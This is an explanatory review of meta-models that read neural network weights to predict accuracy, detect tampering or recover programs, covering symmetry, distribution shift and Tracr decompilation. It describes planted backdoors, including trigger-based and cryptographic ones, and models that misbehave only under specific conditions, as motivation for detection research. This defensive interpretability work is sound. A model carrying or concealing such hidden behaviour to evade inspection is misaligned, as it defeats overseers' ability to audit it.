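# Do meta-models that read neural network weights generalise beyond their synthetic training tasks?

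## What weight-reading meta-models are and what generalisation would mean

A weight-reading meta-model is a neural network that takes the weights of another neural network, called the target network, as input and outputs information about that network. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A toy network may have two thousand of them, and a large language model has billions. The output can be the target network's predicted accuracy, a judgement about whether someone has tampered with it, the program it runs, or an answer in English to a question about its behaviour.

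Let θ be the target network's weights and f_θ(x) its output on an input x. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-model as two functions applied in sequence. The first compresses the weights into a short list of numbers, z = φ(θ), and the second turns that list into an answer, y = g(z). Neither function uses x, so the meta-model produces its answer without running the target network.

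Researchers have not agreed on a name for models that read network weights. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) used "meta-model" for neural networks that take another network's parameters as input, and *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis from the same circle of researchers, defined it in nearly the same words. Other researchers use "weight oracle", "introspector" or "neural functional" to mean much the same thing. *Meta-Models* (2024) and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) apply "meta-model" to networks that process activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a particular input. Processing activations is a different task from reading weights, and in some respects an easier one.

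### Why read weights

A network's weights and its architecture, the plan of how its units connect, together determine what the network does on every input. Atkinson (2024) starts from this fact in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* and asks why researchers don't simply train a function from weights to interpretation.

Testing shows only how a network behaved on the inputs that someone tried, and methods based on activations share this limit. For instance, the language models in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* answer questions in English about another model's activations, but someone must first run that other model on a text. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) calls such methods reactive. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares weight reading to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

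Backdoors are the usual example of behaviour that testing misses. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose an image classifier labels photographs correctly unless there is a small yellow square in the corner, in which case it always outputs "aeroplane". An ordinary test set contains no yellow squares, so the classifier passes. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* extends the concern to language models that misbehave only in very specific circumstances, whether or not an attacker planted the behaviour.

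Reading weights requires white-box access, meaning that the examiner has the network's weights. A customer of a commercial chatbot has only black-box access, meaning that they can run the model on inputs and see the outputs. Some methods build a description of a network from its responses to a fixed set of probe inputs, and Han and colleagues note in their survey that these methods work even for black boxes. But their results depend on the choice of inputs, a dependence that weight reading was supposed to remove.

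A network's weights determine its behaviour, but that does not mean anyone can work out the behaviour from them. Kabra and colleagues cite a cryptographic backdoor designed by Draguns and colleagues, for which no polynomial-time method can find a triggering input. This defeats testing, and the backdoor may also be hard for meta-models to detect from the weights. Kabra and colleagues expect that a meta-model would have to carry out parts of the target network's computation to detect it.

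A more ordinary obstacle is that language models have far more weights than they can read at once. iter.ca gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and can take in 131,072 tokens (word-pieces) at a time. At one weight per token, the model could read 0.0016% of its own weights. Packing 4,096 weights into each token's slot would raise the share to 6.71%, but it's doubtful that a model could make much sense of them in that form.

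Researchers have therefore mostly worked with tiny target networks or with small changes to large ones, usually LoRA adapters. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, normally alters every weight matrix W in full. A LoRA adapter instead keeps W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, has 131,072, so it takes little compute and memory to train, store and feed into another network.

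### Choosing the answer first

To train a meta-model, researchers need many target networks, each labelled with the right answer. For some questions, the answers are easy to get. Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on test images, and read its learning rate from the training log. The survey by Han and colleagues lists large public collections of this kind, including one of more than 1.7 million three-layer image classifiers that differ in settings such as the learning rate and the random seed.

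The questions that interest interpretability researchers have no such labels. Nobody knows which programs ordinary transformers (the architecture behind current language models) learn, so, as *Tracr* notes, it is unclear whether an interpretation of one has succeeded. Fully interpreted models, each paired with its correct explanation, would make good training data, but researchers could produce them only if they had already solved interpretability.

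The standard remedy is to choose the answer first and then build a network that fits it. Researchers repeat this thousands of times with different answers, then train the meta-model to recover each answer from the network's weights. These networks are the training population, and a behaviour or structure that someone deliberately built into a network is a planted property.

There are several ways to build the networks a meta-model trains on. Baker generated random programs in RASP, a small language in which every program has a matching transformer, and used the Tracr compiler to turn each program directly into weights, without training. Langosco and colleagues trained about 4,000 image classifiers, some clean and some with backdoors; *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) treats this approach as one of two main families of backdoor detection. Kabra and colleagues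 made toy transformers with deliberate but harmless flaws, for instance by setting some hidden units' weights to zero. *LoRAcles* trained up to 100,000 LoRA adapters on small sets of documents, so that questions about the documents could serve as questions about the adapters. iter.ca proposes training networks to follow a randomly generated flow chart and having the meta-model draw the chart.

Training examples for meta-models take more resources to produce than most machine-learning data, because each one is a whole network, where a typical example is usually a picture or a paragraph. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, identify the limited number of labelled fine-tuned models as a central obstacle and create extra examples by averaging the weights of existing ones.

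Atkinson identifies a deeper tension in the remedy. Researchers don't need a meta-model to find a property they already know about, such as a backdoor they planted. A meta-model is useful only on networks that weren't built to have known properties, and whether it works on those depends on how far it generalises from the purpose-built networks.

### The same network in a different order

Before any harder kind of generalisation comes up, a meta-model has to cope with the fact that one function corresponds to a great many lists of weights. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

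h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 4x₂ + 1)

output = 3h₁ − h₂

On the input (3, 1), the first unit gives 5 and the second gives 2, so the output is 3 × 5 − 2 = 13. Now swap the two hidden units and let each keep its own connections. The first unit gives 2 and goes into the output with weight −1; the second gives 5 and goes in with weight 3. The output is −2 + 15 = 13, and the two versions agree on every other input as well, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The lists of weights look like this:

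| | First unit: weights, bias | Second unit: weights, bias | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 0 | −1, 4, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Swapped | −1, 4, 1 | 2, −1, 0 | −1, 3 |

All eight positions now hold a different number, but the function is the same. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, then W₂P · ReLU(Pᵀ(W₁x + b)) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b), because ReLU acts on each unit separately and PPᵀ is the identity matrix.

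This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 16 units, the size that Kabra and colleagues used, has 16! possible orderings, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. Further layers multiply that number, and a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, can be reordered in a similar way. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the output.

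Training doesn't put a network's units in a consistent order. It starts from random weights, so the unit that ends up as number 3 in one run may be number 11 in the next. A meta-model that treats the weights as a plain list must either learn that lists differing only in the order of units represent the same function, or memorise the lists in its training population.

One response is to build the symmetry into the meta-model's architecture, so that reordering the target network's hidden units cannot change the answer. Some designs do this by sharing weights across positions, much as image networks do to recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. Others treat the target network as a graph. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* that the prominent designs for plain feed-forward networks can approximate any continuous property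 that depends only on the function the target network computes. The theorem guarantees that a suitable meta-model exists even with the symmetry built in, but it does not show whether training on a few thousand examples will find it. Atkinson also complains that the graph versions are slow and use a lot of memory, and that the weight-sharing versions need careful design for each new kind of target network.

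Augmentation is the easier response, and according to *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) it was the usual one before symmetric architectures. Researchers add copies of each target network to the training population, with the neurons reordered and the label unchanged, so that the meta-model can learn that the order doesn't matter. Atkinson found gains up to 400 reordered copies per network. That is still a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so the meta-model must infer the general rule from a sample.

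The third response is canonical ordering, which puts every network into one standard arrangement before the meta-model receives it. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) uses the simplest rule and sorts the hidden units by their first weight. This turns both rows of the table above into the second row. The rule is brittle because a tiny change can swap two units with first weights of 0.500 and 0.501. A more robust method aligns every network with a common reference by matching units that have similar connections. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches units by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing networks from different seeds. But the matching algorithms find only approximate solutions, so *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) keeps a symmetric architecture as well as aligning the networks.

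LoRA adapters trained on one base model largely avoid the reordering problem, because every adapter starts from the same units in the same order. But each adapter stores its change to the model as a product of two factors, BA, and for any invertible matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A have the same product, so infinitely many pairs of factors describe the same change. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) warn in *W2T* that a meta-model may fit the particular factors and miss the change they encode. They remove this ambiguity by using two standard matrix decompositions to convert each adapter to a canonical form.

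### Kinds of distribution shift

Symmetry is the part of the problem with a clean mathematical answer. The rest concerns distribution shift, a difference in kind between the target networks used for training and those used for testing. The shifts that researchers have tried, or would need to try, run roughly from mild to severe:

| Shift | Training population | Test networks |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | One recipe, many random starting points | The same recipe, fresh starting points |
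| New data or tasks | Models fine-tuned on some topics | Models fine-tuned on other topics or with other settings |
| New behaviours | Networks with harmless flaws | Networks with backdoors |
| New architectures and sizes | Small networks of one shape | Larger or differently connected networks |
| Learned instead of compiled weights | Transformers that a compiler wrote from code | Transformers that learned from data |
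| Naturally arising instead of planted properties | Models with a behaviour that someone put there | Models with whatever ordinary training produced |

When researchers test on a random tenth of their networks, held back from training, the score usually measures little more than the kind of generalisation in the first row. Atkinson calls success at this level encouraging but adds that useful meta-models must generalise over far more dimensions.

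The second row includes changes unrelated to the property in question. Boëlle and colleagues varied the rank of the test adapters, the learning rate and the length of training, but kept the tasks the same. Such changes expose shortcuts, which are surface regularities that let a meta-model answer correctly on the training population without detecting the property. For example, if the backdoored networks in that population all trained for longer than the clean ones and so had larger weights, a meta-model could score perfectly by measuring the size of the weights. It would fail on clean networks that had trained for a long time.

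A meta-model that picks from a fixed list of behaviours cannot name a new one, whereas a language model that answers in sentences could in principle. Kabra and colleagues instead asked their meta-model about general signs of abnormality, which a backdoor might share with a harmless flaw.

Some meta-models cannot be tested on new architectures because their input size is fixed. One that expects a list of 2,000 numbers, for example, cannot accept a network with 3,000 weights. Graph-based designs can read networks of different shapes, though Han and colleagues still list transfer between architectures among the field's unsolved problems. As for size, Atkinson noted in December 2024 that every paper so far had used a medium-sized meta-model to read a small or tiny network. *LoRAcles* has since read adapters to Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

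Baker built intermediate stages between compiled and learned weights. Compiled transformers have sparse, tidy weights that look nothing like trained ones. In Baker's second population, the compiled network's internal signals are compressed into fewer dimensions. The third consists of networks trained from random weights to imitate a compiled one block by block. Even these are more constrained than an ordinary transformer, whose individual blocks are not trained to match those of another network.

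The last row is the hardest to test because there are again no labels. If a meta-model reports that an ordinary language model has some unsuspected behaviour, researchers have no record to compare the report with. They can sometimes check it afterwards by running the model to see whether a reported trigger sets off the behaviour, but this check doesn't work for a report that nothing is wrong. Real cases also tend to combine several rows. Going from compiled toy transformers to a commercial language model changes the size, the origin of the weights and the nature of the property at once.

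### Scoring a detector

For yes-or-no questions such as whether a network has a backdoor, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Suppose two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.5, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The backdoored network scores higher in three of the four possible backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

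A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At an AUROC of 0.93, Kabra and colleagues' detector caught 94% of backdoored networks at a setting that also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 10 networks in a batch of 1,000 had backdoors, that setting would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean networks.

AUROC also depends only on how the scores rank, so it can overstate how well a detector works under distribution shift. If all networks of a new kind, clean and backdoored, score higher than the old ones did, the detector may still rank the new networks as well as it ranked the old ones, which would leave its AUROC unchanged. But a threshold set on the old networks would flag nearly all the new ones.

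## Predicting a network's accuracy and training data from its weights

Research on meta-models began with predicting accuracy and training settings, for which labels are easy to obtain and researchers don't have to deliberately give the networks a property to detect. The practical value of predicting accuracy is debatable, since running a network is usually an easier way to learn it. But the easily obtained labels make it easy to test a predictor on unfamiliar networks.

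According to the survey by Han and colleagues, most earlier work on weights analysed their symmetries and treated each network as the finished product of training. Around 2020, researchers began to use collections of trained networks as data.

### Accuracy from 56 numbers

For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). All the classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights, but they differed in settings such as the learning rate, how the starting weights were set, and the share of the training images used.

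The researchers reduced each network to 56 numbers. For each of its four layers they took the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles, once for the connection weights and once for the biases (4 × 2 × 7 = 56). A standard regression method based on decision trees then learned to map these numbers to test accuracy. They scored it with R², which compares the predictor's errors with those of always guessing the average:

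R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictor) / (mean squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. On held-out networks, the trees scored 0.984 to 0.993, depending on the dataset. They did slightly worse, 0.970 to 0.989, when given all 4,970 weights as a plain list. Predictions from the training settings alone scored 0.918 to 0.935, so the weights contain information about how training turned out that is hard to get from the settings.

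This success is partly due to easy cases, because many of the networks had learned nothing and still had the accuracy of a random guess. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, two common optimisers, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every network that failed and above 0.1 in every other network. All biases started at zero, so a small maximum probably means that training had hardly changed them. A predictor can identify these failed networks without any information about what the successful ones compute.

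Unterthiner and colleagues then applied each predictor, unchanged, to networks trained on a different dataset. The predicted accuracies drifted away from the true ones. Most MNIST networks got more than 60% of images right and no CIFAR-10 network got more than 56%, so a predictor fitted to one group expects the wrong range for the other. But the predictors still put most networks in the right order. The usual measure of this is Kendall's τ:

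τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Random ordering gives a τ of 0, and a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. Across datasets, τ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 within a dataset.

They also tested the predictor on 216 much larger networks of another design, ResNets, trained on colour images. Only the final layer's statistics have the same form in both designs, so the predictor used only those 14 numbers. It correctly ordered 64% to 80% of pairs by test accuracy, depending on the width of the ResNets (τ of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32).

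Unterthiner and colleagues also saw a hint in the ResNet results that the predictor had been estimating training accuracy all along. The small networks did not overfit, meaning that they did about as well on new images as on their training images, so a predictor trained on them could not learn to tell the two accuracies apart. The ResNets did overfit, and in the widest ones the predictions correlated more strongly with training accuracy (τ of 0.50) than with test accuracy (0.32).

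### What statistics leave out

Summary statistics avoid the permutation problem because a mean or a median does not depend on order. For the same reason, they discard which weight connects to which. In the earlier example, the network's two hidden units give 5 and 2 on the input (3, 1), and the output is 3 × 5 − 2 = 13. If we swap the incoming weights and biases of the two units but leave the output weights where they are, the units give 2 and 5, and the output is 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. The first-layer weights are still 2, −1, −1 and 4, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.5, and every other summary statistic is also unchanged, even though the network now computes a different function.

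Two other kinds of input keep the connections. The first treats the weights as a sequence of tokens, as a language model treats a text. Each token is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, it holds the weights of one unit, so the two hidden units above become (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 4, 1). The meta-model adds a marker for each token's position in the network, and its attention layers combine information across tokens. For larger networks, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues cut each layer's weights into chunks of 230 numbers, ignoring the boundaries between units (*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, 2025). This works for any architecture, but the meta-model must learn which numbers belong together.

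The second alternative is a graph, used by meta-models called graph metanetworks. Each unit of the target network becomes a node, each weight becomes an edge, and the biases become labels on the nodes. The small network above has five nodes (two inputs, two hidden units and an output) and six edges. The meta-model keeps a list of numbers for every node. In each round it updates a node's list using the lists of its neighbours and the weights on the edges between them, and at the end it pools all the nodes and computes an answer. Sums and averages don't depend on the order of the nodes, so properly reordering the hidden units cannot change the result. The mismatched swap does produce a different graph, because the edge with weight 3 now starts from a different unit.

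The memory needed to process a graph grows quickly with the size of the network. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) converted a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) with about 21 million weights into a graph of 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. A meta-model with more than one round of updates on that graph did not fit on a processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. The paper therefore runs one round at full detail, then merges the units of each attention head or layer into a single node. The coarsest version of the graph has 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further rounds require almost no additional memory or computation.

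### General representations

A predictor trained only on accuracy may learn only the few features that accuracy depends on. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, wanted a description of a network that could answer many questions, so they trained their meta-model without labels. An encoder compresses the network's tokens into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original weights from that list. The encoder is also trained to produce similar lists for altered copies of the same network and dissimilar lists for different networks. The copies have their units reordered and some weights erased. After this training, the researchers fitted a linear formula from the lists to each property of interest.

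On toy networks with 100 weights each, an encoder trained with erasing alone explained 67% of the variation in unseen networks' weights. Adding the reordered copies raised this to 84%.

On Unterthiner and colleagues' four populations of networks, a linear model predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.91 to 0.96 from the learned representation and 0.79 to 0.83 from weight statistics. Part of this gap comes from using a linear model, since decision trees had predicted accuracy much better from similar statistics. The representation also predicted the learning rate, optimiser and activation function, though less reliably.

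Schürholt and colleagues also tested distribution shift on a harder target, the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy. Even within a dataset, R² was only 0.27 to 0.49. Across datasets, τ ranged from −0.04 to 0.39 and averaged about 0.13, so roughly 56% of network pairs were in the right order. The ordering was close to random for most pairs of datasets, although the paper describes it as recovered "to a significant degree". These small networks hardly overfit, so there was little gap to predict.

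### Random seeds and near-twins

Both groups worried that how they built a population could make a predictor look better than it was, but they reached opposite conclusions about random seeds.

Unterthiner and colleagues used one seed for each combination of settings. They had examined an earlier collection by Jiang and colleagues, which used three seeds per combination and allowed the three networks to be split between the training and test sets. In that collection, the variance of the generalisation gap was about a hundred times smaller among networks that differed only in seed than across all the networks. A predictor could therefore do well on a test network by recognising its similarity to a training network with the same settings.

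Schürholt and colleagues raised another problem with sharing a seed across many networks. Networks with the same seed and initialisation method start from the same point and stay clustered after training. In Unterthiner and colleagues' populations, a simple classifier could identify the initialisation method from the raw weights 91% to 96% of the time. When Schürholt and colleagues drew fresh seeds for their own networks, the clusters dispersed and the initialisation method became much harder to identify.

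A population in which only the seed varies is no better as a test, because its networks develop so similarly during training that plain statistics track their accuracy closely. Populations that vary both the seed and the settings are the hardest, and so the most informative.

### Recognising what a network was trained to recognise

Accuracy is a single number that depends on training as a whole. Atkinson instead tried to predict the category of object that a network had learned to detect, which depends more on what the network computes.

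Each of the 60,000 target networks began as SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 1.2 million weights, already trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Atkinson replaced the last 400,000 or so weights with random numbers and retrained them to distinguish one randomly chosen category from the other 999, which gave about 60 networks per category. Since all the networks built on the same existing visual features, Atkinson hoped the new weights would look broadly alike across categories and leave the meta-model with fewer irrelevant differences to exploit.

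The meta-model was a transformer with 400 million weights, more than 300 times the size of each target network. It received the seven retrained weight matrices as seven tokens and scored each of the 1,000 categories. At first it overfitted quickly, and the right category was among its ten highest scores for 47% of held-out networks. After Atkinson added reordered copies of the training networks, that figure rose to 86.2%, and the top-scoring category was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

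Those held-out networks were produced the same way, with new seeds. To test a small distribution shift, Atkinson trained a few networks to detect two categories instead of one and gave them to the same meta-model. Ideally, the meta-model would give its two highest scores to the two correct categories.

| Highest scores counted | 2 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right category | 28.8% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
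| At least one, by chance | 0.4% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 75.0% |
| Both right categories | 1.4% | 8.1% | 45.7% | 87.1% |
| Both, by chance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

These results are far above chance, so the meta-model had not relied entirely on some quirk of single-category networks. But each correct category appeared in the top ten only about 32% of the time on average ((56.0 + 8.1) / 2), compared with 86.2% for the original networks. The training may explain part of this drop, because every training network had exactly one correct category and the meta-model was penalised for giving any probability to a second. If that were the only cause, however, the meta-model should still have placed at least one of the two categories in its top ten as often as before, and it did so for only 56.0% of networks.

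In a second test, Atkinson checked directly for shortcuts using the mismatched swap described above, in which neurons change places but their connections do not follow. This wrecks the network's behaviour but leaves each layer's weight statistics intact. After one layer was scrambled, a meta-model's accuracy would fall to chance if it tracked behaviour perfectly, and would not fall at all if it used only the statistics of each layer.

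The result fell between the two. The meta-model still did much better than chance with one layer scrambled, but did worse with each additional scrambled layer, so it used some information about connections. However, its outputs also looked confident for networks that no longer detected the category.

The test doesn't show where the remaining accuracy came from. One scramble leaves six of the seven matrices largely intact, and they may still contain real traces of the category. Augmentation may also have contributed. Training a meta-model on up to 400 reorderings of each network teaches it to treat order as irrelevant, which it can do crudely by making little use of order even when order matters.

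A smaller experiment with text-processing networks showed that a meta-model can need a very large training set even to tell two simple rules apart. Atkinson trained recurrent networks with 5,000 weights to accept either all strings made only of the letter a, or only such strings of even length. The meta-model had to predict which rule a network followed. Its mean squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

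### New populations and unseen architectures

The problem with seeds persists for larger target networks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say that the existing collections of ResNet-18s (image classifiers with about 11 million weights) and vision transformers vary only in the random seed and are not fully public. They built new collections that also vary the learning rate and the strength of regularisation.

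On the new ResNet-18 population, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that layer statistics still predicted the ranking by accuracy well, with a τ of 0.837. An ordinary graph metanetwork reached 0.900 and their hierarchical version 0.902. The differences were larger when only a tenth of the training networks were available, with statistics scoring 0.677, the ordinary graph metanetwork 0.744 and the best hierarchical version 0.860. Because training many large networks takes a lot of compute, the result with less data may matter more in practice than the one with full data.

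They also trained on vision transformers of varying shapes and tested on shapes that had not appeared in training:

| Method | Kendall's τ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.795 | 0.554 |
| Ordinary graph metanetwork | 0.577 | 0.491 |
| Hierarchical graph metanetwork | 0.863 | 0.962 |

Predictions from weight statistics again ranked the networks well but were poorly calibrated, much as when Unterthiner and colleagues changed the dataset. The hierarchical design got both the ranking and the calibration right, which is the best evidence so far that an accuracy predictor can handle new architectures. The shift was limited, though, because all the networks were vision transformers and the test networks were within the training networks' size range of about 2 million to 48 million weights.

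*CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) provides a less direct test, because its graph metanetwork outputs weights rather than a statement about a network. It reads a trained "teacher" network and a smaller "student" made by pruning the teacher, then adjusts the student's weights before the student trains to imitate the teacher. The score is the number of training steps an unadjusted student needs divided by the number an adjusted one needs, so a score above 1 means the adjustment helped. The results bear on weight reading because a good adjustment requires some information about what the teacher computes.

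One version of CrossGMN was trained on tiny networks that each store the image of one handwritten digit. It was still useful, but less so, on networks that store pictures of clothing. In the three cases Dayan and colleagues tried, the median speed-up fell from 8.89 to 3.78, from 5.20 to 2.18 and from 4.07 to 3.09.

Another version learned from image classifiers with one or two hidden layers of 16 or 32 units. Its median speed-up was 1.28 on held-out teachers of those shapes and 1.38 on teachers with a single, wider layer of 64 units. On teachers with four layers of 16 units it was 0.87, so the adjustment slowed training. This meta-model, trained only on shallow teachers, generalised to wider teachers but not to deeper ones. None of the experiments went beyond about 200,000 weights.

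### Training on networks from the internet

If purpose-built populations are too uniform, researchers can instead use networks that people have already published. Falk and colleagues downloaded 2,000 image models, with 171 billion weights in total, from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. About half appeared to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, and the other half came with no information about their training data. Nearly a third had names that didn't make their architecture clear.

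Because they had so few labels, Falk and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder like those of Schürholt and colleagues on chunks of weights. They left out the reordered copies because nobody can tell which reorderings leave a network's output unchanged when its architecture is unknown.

Their main results concern generating weights. The method samples new weights near the encodings of existing networks, as a starting point for further training. On average over 25 image architectures, models that started this way reached 60.5% accuracy on ImageNet after five passes through the data, compared with 40.4% from random weights. Variety in the encoder's training population clearly helped here. An encoder trained only on a uniform population of ResNet-18s led to 30.7%, worse than starting from random weights.

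In the same group of experiments, Falk and colleagues tested an unseen type of data. They generated starting weights for GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million weights, and found that it learned from web text faster than when it started with standard random weights. They call this generalisation to a new modality, but caution that some of the downloaded image models may have been trained jointly on text. Either way, faster learning is not evidence that the encoder could predict a language model's accuracy.

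When Falk and colleagues did test prediction, the varied training population was a disadvantage. They used ResNet-18s from three laboratory collections and fitted a fresh linear formula to each collection:

| Encoder trained on | R² for accuracy, CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-100 networks | Tiny ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory networks (CIFAR-10) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Laboratory networks (CIFAR-100) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
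| Hugging Face models | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Falk and colleagues suggest that an encoder for such varied networks has to retain finer detail, which makes any one property harder to extract with a linear formula. The laboratory encoders transferred well between datasets, but the step that predicted accuracy from their encodings always used labelled networks from the test dataset, whereas Unterthiner and colleagues had kept their whole predictor fixed.

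These scores may also partly reflect training time. Each network appeared at seven stages, from the first pass through the data to the twenty-fifth, and accuracy normally rises over that period. The stage could be predicted from each of the three encodings with an R² of at least 0.90, so a formula that mostly estimated training time could probably predict accuracy well too.

### LoRA adapters

*W2T* studies the same questions in LoRA adapters, which are small enough to read in full. Han and colleagues convert each adapter to its canonical form, then make one token for each rank of each adapted matrix. Each token combines an input direction, an output direction and the strength of the link between them.

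They trained the meta-model on several collections of adapters. One has 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on pictures of a different celebrity, and the task is to predict attributes such as grey hair or a hat. Another has 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on a single short text, and the task is to predict the emotions in the text. A third has 10,000 adapters trained on the same school science questions with different settings, and the task is to predict their accuracy.

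Han and colleagues divided each collection of adapters 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the test adapters have the same base model and general recipe as the training ones. The test celebrities are new, but the list of attributes is the same. In the accuracy task, even the training questions are the same.

Under these conditions, the results depended heavily on the prediction task. Predicted and true accuracy had a correlation of 0.99. The average AUROC was 0.90 for the celebrities' attributes but only 0.61 for emotions, perhaps because one short text changes the weights too little.

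Two further experiments tested meta-models on weights from outside the collection they were trained on. In the first, a meta-model trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached an AUROC of 0.892 on adapters for version 1.5, almost matching the 0.893 of one trained on version 1.5 adapters. The two versions are closely related, so this is a mild shift.

The second experiment changed the task. Han and colleagues took the W2T meta-model that had learned to predict accuracy on science questions and, without further training, used its internal representation to find adapters for the same task as a given example. The pool of 1,296 adapters covered four tasks in about equal numbers, so a random ordering would score about 25% on their measure, which rewards relevant adapters near the top of the list. W2T scored 99% for a harder set of science questions, the task most similar to the one it had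 trained on. It scored 88% for programming and 51% for yes-or-no reading questions. For mathematics word problems it scored 25%, no better than random and below the 33% from comparing the raw weights directly.

### Which shifts the predictors survive

Accuracy predictors work well on networks trained with new seeds and new training settings. When the dataset changes, their estimates are no longer calibrated, but they retain much of their ability to rank networks by accuracy, so they could still help someone choose among similar networks. They can also handle new architectures within one family and range of sizes. Beyond that, a predictor trained on tiny networks ranked ResNets weakly, though better than chance, and CrossGMN failed on deeper teachers.

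Much of this robustness probably arises because successful training changes the size and spread of the weights in similar ways across many networks. A predictor of accuracy can use those changes without tracking what any network computes. Atkinson's categories depend more on the connections between particular units, and merely adding a second category removed most of the accuracy in predicting them. The properties that interpretability researchers care about, such as the algorithm a network runs, are more like these categories than like a network's accuracy.

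## Turning transformer weights back into program code

The most complete description a meta-model could give of a network's algorithm is a program that does the same thing. Researchers could check the program without knowing the right answer in advance, by running it and the network on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The Tracr compiler, which turns code into weights, can supply training examples, so researchers have trained meta-models called decompilers to turn weights back into code.

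### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the programming language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021. Its operations correspond to a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position separately. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others.

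A program starts with two sequences, the input's tokens and their positions, and computes further sequences of the same length. The version that researchers compile into weights has five operations, which Baker matches to transformer parts:

| Operation | What it does | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Compares all pairs of positions and marks those that pass a test, such as "equal" | Attention |
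| Aggregate | Averages the values at the positions that each position selected | Attention and MLP |
| SelectorWidth | Counts the positions that each position selected | Attention and MLP |
| Map | Applies a function to every value | MLP |
| SequenceMap | Combines two sequences, position by position | MLP |

Suppose three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 4, and one of them selects the last two. Aggregate gives that position (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, and SelectorWidth gives it 2.

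### From code to weights

Baker works through a program that counts how often each token occurs in the input. For "hello" the right output is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP needs two lines:

```
same   = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
counts = SelectorWidth(same)
```

The Tracr compiler works out every value that each variable can take and gives each value its own slot in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every block reads from and adds to. At a position with the letter l, the slot for "token is l" holds 1 and the slots for the other letters hold 0. Other slots represent "count is 1", "count is 2" and so on, and hold 0 until the program writes to them.

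Select becomes the weights of an attention head. Multiplied together, the head's query and key weights form a table that shows which tokens each token attends to:

| Token | Start marker | h | e | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| l | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tracr scales these entries up so far that the selected positions share the head's attention equally and the others get practically none.

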